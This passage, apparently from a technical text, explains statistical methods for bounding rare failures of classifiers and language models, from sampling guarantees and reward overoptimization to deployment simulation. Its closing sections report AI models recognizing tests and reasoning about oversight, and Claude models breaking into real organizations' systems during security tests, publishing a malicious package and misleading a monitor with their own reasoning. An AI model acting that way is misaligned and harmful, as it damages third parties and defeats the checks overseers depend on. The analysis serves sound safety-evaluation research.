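For $\varepsilon = 0.01\%$ and an error probability of 0.5% for this step, Blohm and colleagues need 989,534 images. That is about 19 times the roughly 53,000 clean draws needed for a single corner fixed in advance, because the corner may be chosen after sampling. A tighter argument needs only about 306,000 images, because at most two sampled points determine the edges of any largest empty corner. The final guarantee covers only confident inputs, so $\varepsilon$ must be divided by their share of all inputs. If at least 1% of inputs reach confidence $\kappa$, fewer than 1% of those inputs are less robust than the sample indicated.

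Whether such a result covers the true worst case depends on the oracle. PGD reports the nearest violation it found, but a nearer one may exist, so the guarantee only concerns what PGD would find on new inputs. The other oracle in the main experiments, auto_LiRPA, computes linear bounds and reports a distance within which it has proved there is no violation. It is much slower, taking about four hours on a network with 1.7 million parameters even with 31,635 images and a looser guarantee of 5%. For the largest network, with 9.5 million parameters, the researchers used PGD.

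The researchers made 230 runs on 40 networks and compared each result with 10,000 fresh test images. The guarantee held on the test images in 211 runs. They did not have a million new images to sample, so they added random noise to a held-out fifth of the training data (10,000 or 12,000 originals). As with video frames from a few drives, many samples came from far fewer sources. Strictly, the guarantee covers only further noisy copies of the same originals.

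Blohm and colleagues also prove how the guarantee weakens when the test distribution differs from the real one. If the two distributions never disagree about the probability of any event by more than $\Lambda$ (their *total variation distance*), the bound becomes

$$\frac{\varepsilon + \Lambda}{p_{\min} - \Lambda}$$

where $p_{\min}$ is the minimum share of confident inputs. With $\varepsilon = 0.01\%$ and $p_{\min} = 1\%$, a $\Lambda$ of 0.1% raises the bound from 1% to 12%, and a $\Lambda$ of 0.5% pushes it above 100%. A program can easily tell noisy images from clean ones, so $\Lambda$ in the experiments was probably close to 1. The two recorded numbers may have shifted much less than the images did, which would explain why the bounds mostly held. That is good evidence for the method, but the theorem does not predict it.

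### The share of perturbations that fail

The second intermediate claim fixes an input $x$ and averages over the changes to it. For a perturbation distribution $\omega$,

$$\Pr_{x' \sim \omega(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,x' \text{ is a violation}\,] \;\le\; \theta$$

PROVERO's sampled checks support claims of this kind. Researchers call the probability of no violation the network's *probabilistic robustness*. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) describes it as the probability that an attack fails, but the "attack" here is a random draw.

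The argument for this measure is that worst-case analysis is too conservative. A worst-case verifier rejects a region for a single violation, even one that differs from the original image in one pixel. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025) point out in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* that this verdict does not distinguish an isolated failure from a large unsafe area. Worst-case robustness also lowers ordinary accuracy and can require arbitrarily many training examples. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows that, for some classes of problems, a model can withstand all but a tiny share of perturbations with almost no loss of accuracy and no extra training data. Accepting those rare failures is a good trade-off for a camera with a noisy sensor.

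A claim that leaves out some of the cases is a bad one to rely on against an adversary, who will look for those cases. In the earlier flat-boundary example, only 1% of the noisy copies failed, yet an adversary could cause an error with a change 1/167 as long as the noise.

*PROVEN* (2018) reports that it certifies larger perturbations than worst-case analysis "by giving up 0.01% confidence". The 0.01% is the share of random perturbations that may cause errors, not the risk that the certificate is wrong. That share can include every perturbation an adversary could use to cause an error.

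Papers also disagree on how large the share may be. According to *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024), they have accepted anything from 1% to 50%. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, object that the chosen share needs its own justification and that the results become probabilities about probabilities. A full statement might be that, with 99% confidence, for at least 90% of images, at most 1% of perturbations cause an error. Shortening this to "99% robust" keeps only one of the three percentages.

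The tester must also choose the noise distribution $\omega$, but the distribution of real noise is rarely known. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, replace the single distribution with a set of allowed ones and use the one that gives the lowest robustness. In practice, they train a small network to produce a mixture of Gaussians that causes as many errors as possible. On several image classifiers, this gave lower, more cautious estimates of robustness than the usual uniform or Gaussian noise.

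The meaning of the estimate depends on which distributions the set contains. Wang and colleagues prove that if the set contains every distribution on the ball, including those that always produce the same perturbation, the measure becomes the ordinary worst case. A smaller set gives a measure between the average and the worst case. Training may also fail to find the worst distribution in the set, so the resulting estimate can still be too high.

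### Solvers that bound the share

A solver can bound the share of perturbations that fail, and it doesn't need to run the network on random inputs to do so. For example, the two-unit network from the section on complete solvers outputs $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$. If its inputs are spread evenly over the square $[-1, 1]^2$, a solver can bound how often $y \le 1.5$.

The linear relaxation gives $y \le x_1 + 2$, so the property certainly holds where $x_1 \le -0.5$, which is a quarter of the square. A relaxation from below gives $y \ge 2x_1$, so it certainly fails where $x_1 > 0.75$, an eighth of the square. The share of inputs that satisfy the property is therefore between 25% and 87.5%. Splitting on whether a unit is active tightens both bounds:

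| Splits | Certainly satisfied | Certainly violated | Possible range for the satisfied share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 25.0% to 87.5% |
| 1 | 62.5% | 13.3% | 62.5% to 86.7% |
| 2 | 81.3% | 14.1% | 81.3% to 85.9% |
| 3 | 85.9% | 14.1% | 85.9% exactly |

If the requirement is 80%, the solver can stop after two splits. Wang and Tsiotras (2025) present this method, which splits on units, in *BaB-prob* and prove it sound and complete for ReLU networks. They gave it two minutes per question to determine whether a network satisfied a property on at least 95% of noisy inputs. One version answered every question about six fully connected CIFAR-10 networks. On the hardest convolutional network, the better of two versions answered a third. BaB-prob answered 48% of the questions about the ACAS Xu networks, which have only five inputs, while an earlier method that splits the inputs answered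 92%.

The proof of soundness assumes exact branch probabilities, but in the experiments Wang and Tsiotras estimated them by random sampling, with confidence above 99.99% for nearly all answers. A tester can often answer the same question by sampling the network directly. At 99.99% confidence, 180 runs without a failure are enough to show that the network satisfies the property at least 95% of the time. The solver would be more useful for a requirement such as one failure in a billion, where direct sampling is impractical, if it could calculate the branch probabilities exactly.

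The probability of a region can be calculated exactly when the region is a box and the noise in each input is an independent Gaussian, because it is then a product of one-dimensional probabilities. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) use this fact in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*. Their tool divides the input space into boxes and uses linear bounds to prove that some are entirely safe and others entirely unsafe. The safe boxes give a lower limit on the probability of safety, and the unsafe ones give an upper limit. Random samples help the tool decide where to cut, but the limits are valid whatever samples are drawn.

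For one ACAS Xu network, the tool showed in 47 seconds that the probability of satisfying a property is between 98.5% and 100%. For another, it took four minutes to narrow the probability to between 92.4% and 99.2%. A rocket-landing controller with nine inputs was much harder, with intervals 8 to 65 percentage points wide, depending on the network and property. These intervals have no sampling error, but they can be wide, and the researchers acknowledge that the number of boxes can still grow very rapidly as inputs are added.

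Marzari and colleagues use sampling inside an ordinary verifier. A linear relaxation bounds each unit's output with straight lines, which depend on the range of the unit's total. Provable ranges are often too wide, and the errors compound from layer to layer. Their method, PT-LiRPA, runs the network on random inputs from the region and uses the smallest and largest observed totals as the range. Wilks's tolerance limits imply, with a stated confidence, that the resulting bound on the output holds for at least a chosen fraction of the region. In a small example, the true minimum output is −33.0. A standard relaxation gives a lower bound of −42, and PT-LiRPA gives −34.4 from 10,000 samples, with at least 99% confidence that the bound holds for 99.9% of the region.

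To extend the claim to the whole region, Marzari and colleagues use extreme value theory, which uses the spacing of the most extreme samples to estimate how far the true extreme lies beyond the sampled one. In the example, this loosens the bound slightly, to −34.9. On a network that classifies digits, all ten output ranges produced by the method contained the exact ranges.

The extension depends on an assumption about the shape of the distribution's tail, which is hard to justify with many inputs. For example, if a unit adds up 784 pixels with equal weights, and each pixel varies independently and uniformly, the true extreme lies about 48 standard deviations from the centre. Among 350,000 random images, the sample size in the main experiments, the most extreme sum typically lies less than five standard deviations away, so the formula has to extrapolate the rest of the distance. Averaged over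 ten images per network, PT-LiRPA certified perturbations up to 3.6 times as large as a worst-case verifier could, but its certificates for the larger perturbations are not worst-case guarantees.

### Inputs from a shifted distribution

The third intermediate claim allows the input distribution to change by a limited amount. The *density ratio* of an input is how many times likelier it is under the new distribution $Q$ than under the test distribution $D$. If no input has a ratio above $k$, then

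$$\Pr_{x \sim Q}\,[\,x \text{ is a violation}\,] \;\le\; k \cdot \Pr_{x \sim D}\,[\,x \text{ is a violation}\,] \;\le\; k\,\varepsilon$$

The proof just adds up the probabilities of the violations, each of which has grown by a factor of at most $k$. A hundred thousand draws without a violation put the failure rate below 3 in 100,000 at 95% confidence. With $k = 1{,}000$, the rate after the shift is below 3%. With $k$ above about 33,000, the bound exceeds 100% and is useless.

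The bound can be exact. Suppose again that a component fails for all speakers of a certain dialect and nobody else. If these speakers are one customer in a thousand during testing and one in ten after the company enters a new market, then $k$ is 100 and the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 10%.

The bound gives no useful guarantee against someone who can choose a single input. An input that had a one-in-a-trillion chance of appearing in the test is now certain to appear, so the ratio of its probability in use to its probability in testing is a trillion. If the input could never have appeared in testing, the ratio is infinite. The same problem limits what tests can show about a model that recognizes when it is being tested.

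The total variation distance gives a less pessimistic bound if such an adversary controls only some of the traffic. When one request in a thousand comes from an attacker and the rest follow the test distribution, $\Lambda$ is at most 0.1%, so the overall failure rate rises by no more than 0.1 percentage points. That increase may be acceptable for typing errors, but not if a single successful attack leaks a password.

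Justifying $k$ is the hardest part in practice. It is a maximum over all inputs, including those too rare to appear in any sample, so data from the two distributions cannot establish it without assumptions about how the new inputs arise.

### Choosing the best of many samples

With *best-of-n sampling*, the tester does know. A developer draws $n$ answers from a language model and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. Here the reward model is the learned component, the answers are its inputs, and a violation is a bad answer that it scores too highly. The chosen answer must be one of the $n$ draws. The chance that a particular answer is among them is at most $n$ times its chance in a single draw, so the density ratio is at most $n$. More precisely,

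$$\Pr[\text{chosen answer is a violation}] \;\le\; 1-(1-\varepsilon)^n \;\le\; n\,\varepsilon$$

This holds even if an adversary chooses the winner. The first inequality is an equality when violations always get the highest scores, because the developer then keeps a violation whenever one appears.

The cap grows quickly when selection is repeated. A planner that keeps the best of 16 options at each of ten steps can favour a sequence of choices by a factor of $16^{10}$. If a developer retrains the model to imitate the selected answers and then repeats the process, the caps for each round also multiply. The table assumes that 3 in 100,000 ordinary answers are violations.

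| Selection | Largest density ratio | Bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.003% |
| Best of 16 | 16 | 0.05% |
| Best of 1,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| Best of 10, with exact imitation of the winners, four rounds | 10,000 | 30% |
| Best of 16 at each of ten steps | about $10^{12}$ | none |
| Reinforcement learning | no general limit | none |

Reinforcement learning has no such cap because it changes the model's probabilities directly. An answer that the original model would never have produced in practice can become the trained model's usual answer.

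Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model, measured by the *KL divergence*, which is the average logarithm of the density ratio over the new model's answers. With a penalty weight $\beta$, the ideal trained model multiplies the original probability of each answer by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the density ratio is at most $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, which still allows a violation rate of 3 in 100,000 to rise to 66%. Even this cap may not hold in practice, because many reward models have no fixed range and training may not reach the ideal solution.

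A small KL divergence also does not imply a small density ratio. Best-of-6 sampling has a KL divergence of about 0.96 when no scores are tied, and its violation rate in this example is at most 0.018%. Another model with the same divergence could produce violations 13% of the time by making a few very rare answers common and leaving the probabilities of the others nearly unchanged.

### Overoptimization without an attacker

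Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the practical effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgements are too expensive for an experiment of this size, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy models on its labels, then optimized answers against a proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning. As the proxy score kept rising, the gold score rose at first, then levelled off, and fell under enough optimization.

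For best-of-n sampling, a simple formula fitted the gold score well:

$$R = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

Here $R$ is the gain over the original model, $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to zero at $d = a/b$, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Larger proxies allowed more optimization before the decline. Reinforcement learning followed a different curve and had a much larger KL divergence from the original model for a similar gain.

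The experiment used only a search for high scores, with no attacker. The density-ratio cap on best-of-n sampling limits how often the search can select a rare error, but the search can still select errors disproportionately when they appear.

A stronger search can change the result much more. In the gibberish experiment described at the start, random strings never outscored the GPT-5 answers, but strings from a trained model nearly always did. That was a deliberate attack, but it used the same basic procedure as ordinary training against a reward model. A low rate of overrated answers before training is therefore weak evidence about the rate afterwards. To measure the later rate, developers have to draw new answers from the trained model and judge them by something other than the reward model it was trained on.

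## Estimating rare failures of language models

A language model that fails on one query in a million and answers a million queries a day will fail once a day on average. The chance of at least one failure on any given day is

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 63\%$$

An ordinary test set of 1,000 prompts will almost certainly miss a failure that occurs once in a million queries, since it has only a 0.1% chance of producing one. At a billion queries a day, the same rate produces a thousand failures daily.

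Ruling out rare failures by plain sampling takes more test queries than the deployment will handle. To claim with 95% confidence that a deployment of $N$ queries has less than a 5% chance of any failure, a tester using the zero-failure bound needs about $58N$ randomly sampled queries with no failures. For a deployment that handles a million queries a day for a year, that is 21 billion test queries. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate rare failures from far fewer queries, but each method adds an assumption that plain sampling does not need.

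### Random prompts and random answers

A language model usually draws its answer at random, token by token, so the same prompt can get a good answer on one try and a bad one on the next. Let $Q(x)$ be the probability that prompt $x$ gets a bad answer. If prompts come from a distribution $D$, the overall failure rate is the average of $Q(x)$ over $D$.

Models with the same average failure rate can fail in very different ways. If the rate is one in a million, one model might always fail on one prompt in a million and never on the rest, while another might have a one-in-a-million chance of failing on any prompt. A program that sends the second model the same request a million times has a 63% chance of getting at least one bad answer.

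Benchmarks can separate errors tied to particular questions from errors that vary between tries by asking each question several times. *EarthRecord* (2026), a benchmark about land change in satellite images, reports results for models that tried 226 of its questions three times each. Claude Opus 5.5 was right on 88.8% of single tries and got 85.4% of the questions right all three times. If every question had been equally hard for it, the second figure would have been only 70%, so most of its errors came from particular questions, 20 of which it got wrong every time. GPT-6 Luna, a weaker model, was right on 40.4% of single tries but got only 18.6% of the questions right all three times. It got 100 of the 226 questions right on some tries and wrong on others.

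Asking a model the same question three times can show that it is inconsistent, but reveals little about rare failures. A model that gets a question wrong 10% of the time still has a 73% chance of answering it correctly all three times.

### Ten thousand answers to the same request

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent five small open models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test set, without any jailbreak. They first recorded one "greedy" answer per request, which a model builds by always choosing the most likely next token. Then they drew 10,000 random answers to each request and had an automatic judge score them all.

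| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B with few answers per request, but the order reversed after about 1,000 answers. A safety ranking based on one answer per request may therefore not hold for users who repeat a request many times.

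The judge's mistakes matter more than usual here. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, it will flag at least one answer for 63% of the requests, even if the model never fails. The result for Olmo-3-7B limits how much this can explain. Even if every flag on that model were a false alarm, the judge would be wrong only about twice in 100,000 answers. At that rate, false alarms would account for about 18% of requests on Llama-3.1-8B as well, far short of 74%. (This assumes that the judge errs equally often on both models' answers.)

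These figures describe the answers to fixed prompts. They do not include how many users send such requests.

### Importance sampling

Drawing 10,000 answers to every prompt is expensive, and it still misses anything much rarer than one in 10,000. *Importance sampling* draws from a different model that fails more often and then corrects for the difference. Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model under test, the target, gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Let $q(y \mid x)$ be the same probability for the second model, called the *proposal*. The tester draws $k$ answers $y_1, \dots, y_k$ from the proposal and computes

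$$\hat Q(x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(y_i \mid x)}{q(y_i \mid x)}\, h(y_i)$$

where $h$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. The ratio gives less weight to answers that the proposal produces too often.

Suppose only one answer is harmful. The target gives it once in 10,000 tries, and the proposal gives it half the time. Each harmful draw then has a weight of 0.0002. In 500 draws, about 250 are harmful, and the estimate is $250 \times 0.0002 / 500 = 0.0001$, which is the true probability. The typical error is about 4.5% of that value. Direct sampling would need five million draws for the same precision, and 500 direct draws would most likely contain no harmful answer.

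Savings are smaller in practice, because a model can phrase harmful answers in many ways and the importance weights of those answers vary widely. Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. They built their proposal distribution by *activation steering*, which changes a network's internal values while it runs. The difference between the average internal values on harmful and harmless requests gave them a direction associated with refusing. Partly removing that direction makes the model refuse less often. This method requires access to the model's weights.

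The method fails badly when the proposal almost never produces one kind of failure. Suppose the target also gives a second harmful answer nine times in 10,000, so the true rate is 0.1%. If the proposal gives this answer only once in a million tries, a sample of 500 will almost certainly not contain it, and the estimate will again be about 0.01%, ten times too low. Repeating the experiment will usually give the same figure, so the estimate will look reliable. About once in 2,000 experiments, the second answer will appear with a weight of 900 and raise the estimate to about 180%. The formula is correct on average only because these rare overestimates balance the many underestimates.

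Angell and colleagues partly guard against this by mixing the target's own token probabilities into the proposal. This gives every answer the target can produce some chance of being sampled, but that chance can be tiny. If the target contributes half of the mixture at each token, the weight of a 100-token answer can in principle be as large as $2^{100}$. A proposal that refuses less often is a natural way to find answers that comply with harmful requests, but there is no particular reason to expect it to find failures unrelated to refusing, such as a subtly wrong dose in a medical answer.

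Angell and colleagues compared their estimates with 10,000 direct samples, leaving out requests for which direct sampling found nothing harmful. This comparison supports the method's accuracy only down to probabilities of roughly one in 10,000. They also report much smaller probabilities, including five in a trillion for one request to Phi-4, but these are too small to check by direct sampling.

Small changes in wording often matter more than any of these errors. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the most harmful rewording. An accurate estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor predictor of how a model will respond when thousands of people ask the same thing in their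 own words.

### Forecasting the worst prompt

Since prompts vary so much, a few of them may account for most of the danger. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to use a small test to predict how bad the worst prompt in a much larger deployment will be. They call $Q(x)$ the *elicitation probability* of a prompt. It is useful because it gives a number even for prompts that have not yet produced a bad answer. Among 1,000 such prompts, some may have an elicitation probability of one in a billion and others one in a thousand.

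The forecast relies on extreme value theory, which Marzari and colleagues used to extend a sampled bound to a whole region. For a wide class of distributions, the most extreme values follow one of a few standard patterns. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$. They assume that the share of prompts above a given score falls exponentially as the score rises, among the highest scores. They fit this relation to the ten highest scores in the test and extrapolate to larger numbers of prompts.

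Suppose that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-5}$. The size of the exponent falls from 6 to 5, a factor of 5/6. The method assumes that it falls by the same factor with every further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The forecast for the worst of 10,000 prompts is about $10^{-4.2}$, or one in 15,000. For 100,000 prompts it is one in 3,000, and for a million it is one in 780.

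In the main experiments, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts asking about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save computation, Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate without sampling any answers. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the settings they tried for these substances, including smaller tests, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that fell outside a factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

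The method erred in the unsafe direction, by underestimating the risk from the worst prompt, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Jones and colleagues also found that the chance of at least one bad answer in a whole deployment can be high even when no single prompt is likely to produce one, because many small probabilities add up.

The forecast assumes that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution, so it does not cover adaptive attackers. Jones and colleagues describe their simulated users as non-adaptive.

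The method can also miss failures that have a rare trigger, even when users are not adapting. Suppose that one prompt in 50,000 contains a phrase that always causes a failure. A test of 900 prompts has a 1.8% chance of including such a prompt, while a deployment of 90,000 prompts has an 83% chance. If the test does not include one, the ten highest scores do not reflect the problem, and the fitted line extrapolates only from the failures that the test sampled.

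Angell and colleagues ran a similar forecast on their reworded requests, using 30% of them to predict the worst of the rest. The predictions were accurate, but the split was random, so different wordings of the same request could appear on both sides of the split. The result is therefore much stronger evidence about new wordings of known requests than about new requests.

### Probabilities down to one in a billion

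Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton introduced *low-probability estimation*, the problem of estimating how often a language model outputs a particular token when its prompts are drawn at random from a specified distribution. The model always picks the most likely next token, so its output depends only on the prompt. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, study this problem for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

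One of Wu and Hilton's methods applies importance sampling to prompts. It often finds no prompt that triggers the rarest tokens, so it estimates their probability as zero. Another method takes the numbers inside the network just before it chooses a token and splits them into a part that favours the target token and a remainder. It then combines the parts from different prompts. A thousand prompts give a million combinations, which makes rare events easier to find. However, this method treats the two parts as independent, and Parulekar and Liu found that it tends to overestimate the probability of the rarest events.

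Their own method uses *multilevel splitting*, which reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones:

$$\Pr[\text{failure}] = \Pr[E_1]\cdot\Pr[E_2 \mid E_1]\cdots\Pr[\text{failure} \mid E_{m-1}]$$

Each event $E_j$ is closer to the failure than the one before. If each step has a probability of one in ten, six steps together have a probability of one in a million, and a tester can estimate the probability of each step with a few hundred samples. After each step, the method discards the samples that fell short, copies the others and changes the copies slightly. Parulekar and Liu change the network's internal values instead of the text, so they sample from a fitted approximation of the values that real prompts produce.

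They tested it on very small transformers with one, two and four layers. When underestimates and overestimates counted equally, their method was more accurate than Wu and Hilton's second approach on two of the three models and nearly tied on the other. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the older approach could score better because it tends to overestimate. A safety auditor might reasonably prefer it for that reason.

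In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) applied splitting to whole answers, using only query access. They measured how often ten open models and two commercial ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, give extremely long or repetitive answers. The method can produce an estimate from as few as 200 queries. Eshra and colleagues defined the prompt distribution precisely by converting random numbers into tokens with another model's internal map of its vocabulary. The resulting probabilities are useful for comparing models under the same conditions, but they warn against reading them as rates in actual use.

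Splitting estimates the probability of a rare failure by following near misses, so it can work for failures that come in degrees, such as rambling. It doesn't work for a backdoor that has no effect until its whole trigger is present, because such a backdoor produces no near misses.

### Replaying real conversations

Developers care most about the distribution of messages that users will send. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, approximate it with recent ChatGPT conversations. They cut each conversation off after a randomly chosen user message, have the unreleased model write the next answer, and use another model to grade it. The share of bad answers is their forecast of the rate after release. Once the model is released, they can apply the same graders to real traffic to check the forecast's accuracy.

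For *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series. It forecast the rates of 20 kinds of bad behaviour for GPT-5.4, then revised these forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the results. The paper reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases.

The simulation predicted changes much better than OpenAI's usual tests. For the 13 kinds of disallowed content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the direction correctly in 12 cases, compared with seven for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. Compared with assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave exactly like the previous model, the simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours but no better overall on the measure that Williams and colleagues had chosen in advance.

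The largest error involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues trace most of their large errors to differences between the simulated system and the real one. They calculate that with a perfect copy, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5. Changes in what users asked therefore mattered less, at least between these similar models.

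They also searched about 700,000 real answers from after the release for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed beforehand. In that many answers, a behaviour with a rate of 2.86 per 100,000 should appear about 20 times, and has a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. Assuming the automated search detects everything that occurs ten times or more, the union bound puts the chance of missing any of up to ten such behaviours at 5% at most. The search found nothing new, which supports the claim that no unlisted misbehaviour was more common than 2.86 per 100,000.

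OpenAI says the simulation cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A model that answers a billion messages a day could produce 5,000 such failures daily. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

The sample also excludes business customers, conversations with attached files, software that calls the model directly, and users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve models. Outside researchers have no access to these logs. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of older conversations, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is still accurate enough for a rough audit.

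| Source | What the estimate refers to | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Answers to one fixed prompt | The steered model produces every important kind of harmful answer |
| Jones and colleagues | Prompts that a language model wrote on request | Later prompts come from the same source, and the highest scores follow the fitted pattern |
| Parulekar and Liu | Prompts from a specified distribution, with one fixed target token | The fitted internal values resemble those of real prompts |
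| Eshra and colleagues | Artificial prompts built from another model's vocabulary | Severe failures have near misses that lead toward them |
| Williams and colleagues | The next answer in a filtered sample of past ChatGPT conversations | New users behave like past ones, and the simulated system matches the real one |

### When the model can recognize a test

These estimates all assume that a model responds to a test prompt as it would to the same prompt in real use. Joe Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models can often distinguish evaluations from real use. Williams and colleagues measured this for GPT-5.2 by showing transcripts of its work to separate copies of the model and asking whether each came from a test or from real use. They also counted how often its written reasoning discussed the oversight process, a behavior they call "metagaming".

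| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.38% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 1.46% |

Recognizing a test does not prove that a model behaves differently in it. The copies relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. But any model that does behave differently when tested could use the same clues.

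If every test prompt looks like a test, a model that behaves well on such prompts and badly on all others will produce $n$ clean results with probability 1, for any $n$. A model that always behaves well will do the same, so clean results give no reason to favour one explanation over the other. A tester who began with even odds between the two should still have even odds after a trillion clean results.

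The zero-failure bound still holds for the test distribution, but it does not extend to real use, where some prompts have an infinite density ratio because the test distribution gives them zero probability.

A test sample has some value if a few of its prompts pass for real ones, though perhaps very little. Suppose a model misbehaves on 1% of the prompts that seem real to it and never on the others, and it recognizes tests as well as the copies of GPT-5.2 did. In 10,000 scheming tests, only about one prompt would pass for real, so the tester would have about a 1% chance of seeing any misbehaviour. In 10,000 simulated conversations, about 9,490 would pass, and the tester should see about 95 failures.

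This is a strong argument for realistic tests, but the similar percentages for real and simulated traffic do not prove that a model cannot distinguish them. It could label 5% of each as tests and still detect small differences when asked to compare them directly. Williams and colleagues ran such a comparison for coding agents, using another model to simulate the agents' tools. A version of GPT-5.4 was given one real and one simulated continuation of the same task and asked to pick the real one. With a basic simulation, it picked the wrong one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, when the simulator could also consult the original session, the project's code and records of past tool use. A different model, or one trained to spot simulations, might still do better.

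### Tests that reached the real internet

In 2026 several Claude models faced the reverse situation, in which instructions described a real setting as a simulation. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that models had broken into the systems of three organizations during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* added a fourth incident and a detailed analysis in September. The models had to find hidden text on a target machine. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment had left them online.

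Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it. One of them leaked a password or key, which the model used to enter a security company's database. The model repeatedly described the environment as simulated in its written reasoning.

Anthropic first said that the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the exercise. In September, it withdrew this explanation as too strong. The researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points within the incident after adding evidence that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same outputs without the preceding work were much more likely to recognize a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted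 the evidence in a way that justified continuing.

Claude Opus 4.7 behaved differently. It recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. More evidence that the company was real made no difference. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the share of reruns in which it engaged the target from about 69% to 23%, and an explicit prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. What counts as a realistic test therefore varies between models, since one may respond to evidence that the target is real and another to whether access is permitted.

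Anthropic then built a simulated version of the task with no permitted solution. In 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action 82% of the time, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic used another model to try to provoke these actions, and nobody knows how often users set impossible tasks of this kind, so the percentages are not estimates of how often such actions occur in use.

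The two newer models caused harm only after correctly describing the environment as fake. They may have detected real flaws in the simulation and would have stopped on the real internet, or the description may have been a rationalization like Mythos 5's. Both explanations predict the same harmful actions in this test, so repeating it cannot distinguish them. The reruns from the original incidents are more informative because their evidence came from real systems. But even in those reruns, the researchers placed a model in the middle of another model's work and usually sampled only its next step.

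A correct description of the setting is not enough to prevent harm either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that Mythos 5 also took unauthorized actions in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which it was deliberately given internet access.

The incidents also showed that a model's reasoning can mislead an automatic judge. Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, and it flagged only about 1% of the actions because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. Correcting a failure rate for violations the judge misses is therefore unreliable when the judge's input includes text written by the component under test.

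## Safety properties that sampling can support

A sampled failure rate is a sound basis for a safety decision when five conditions hold:

- *Harm adds up over many uses.* If a program wrongly rejects 0.1% of a million valid forms, it causes 1,000 problems, and halving the rate halves the harm. A rate is less useful where a single failure does most of the damage.
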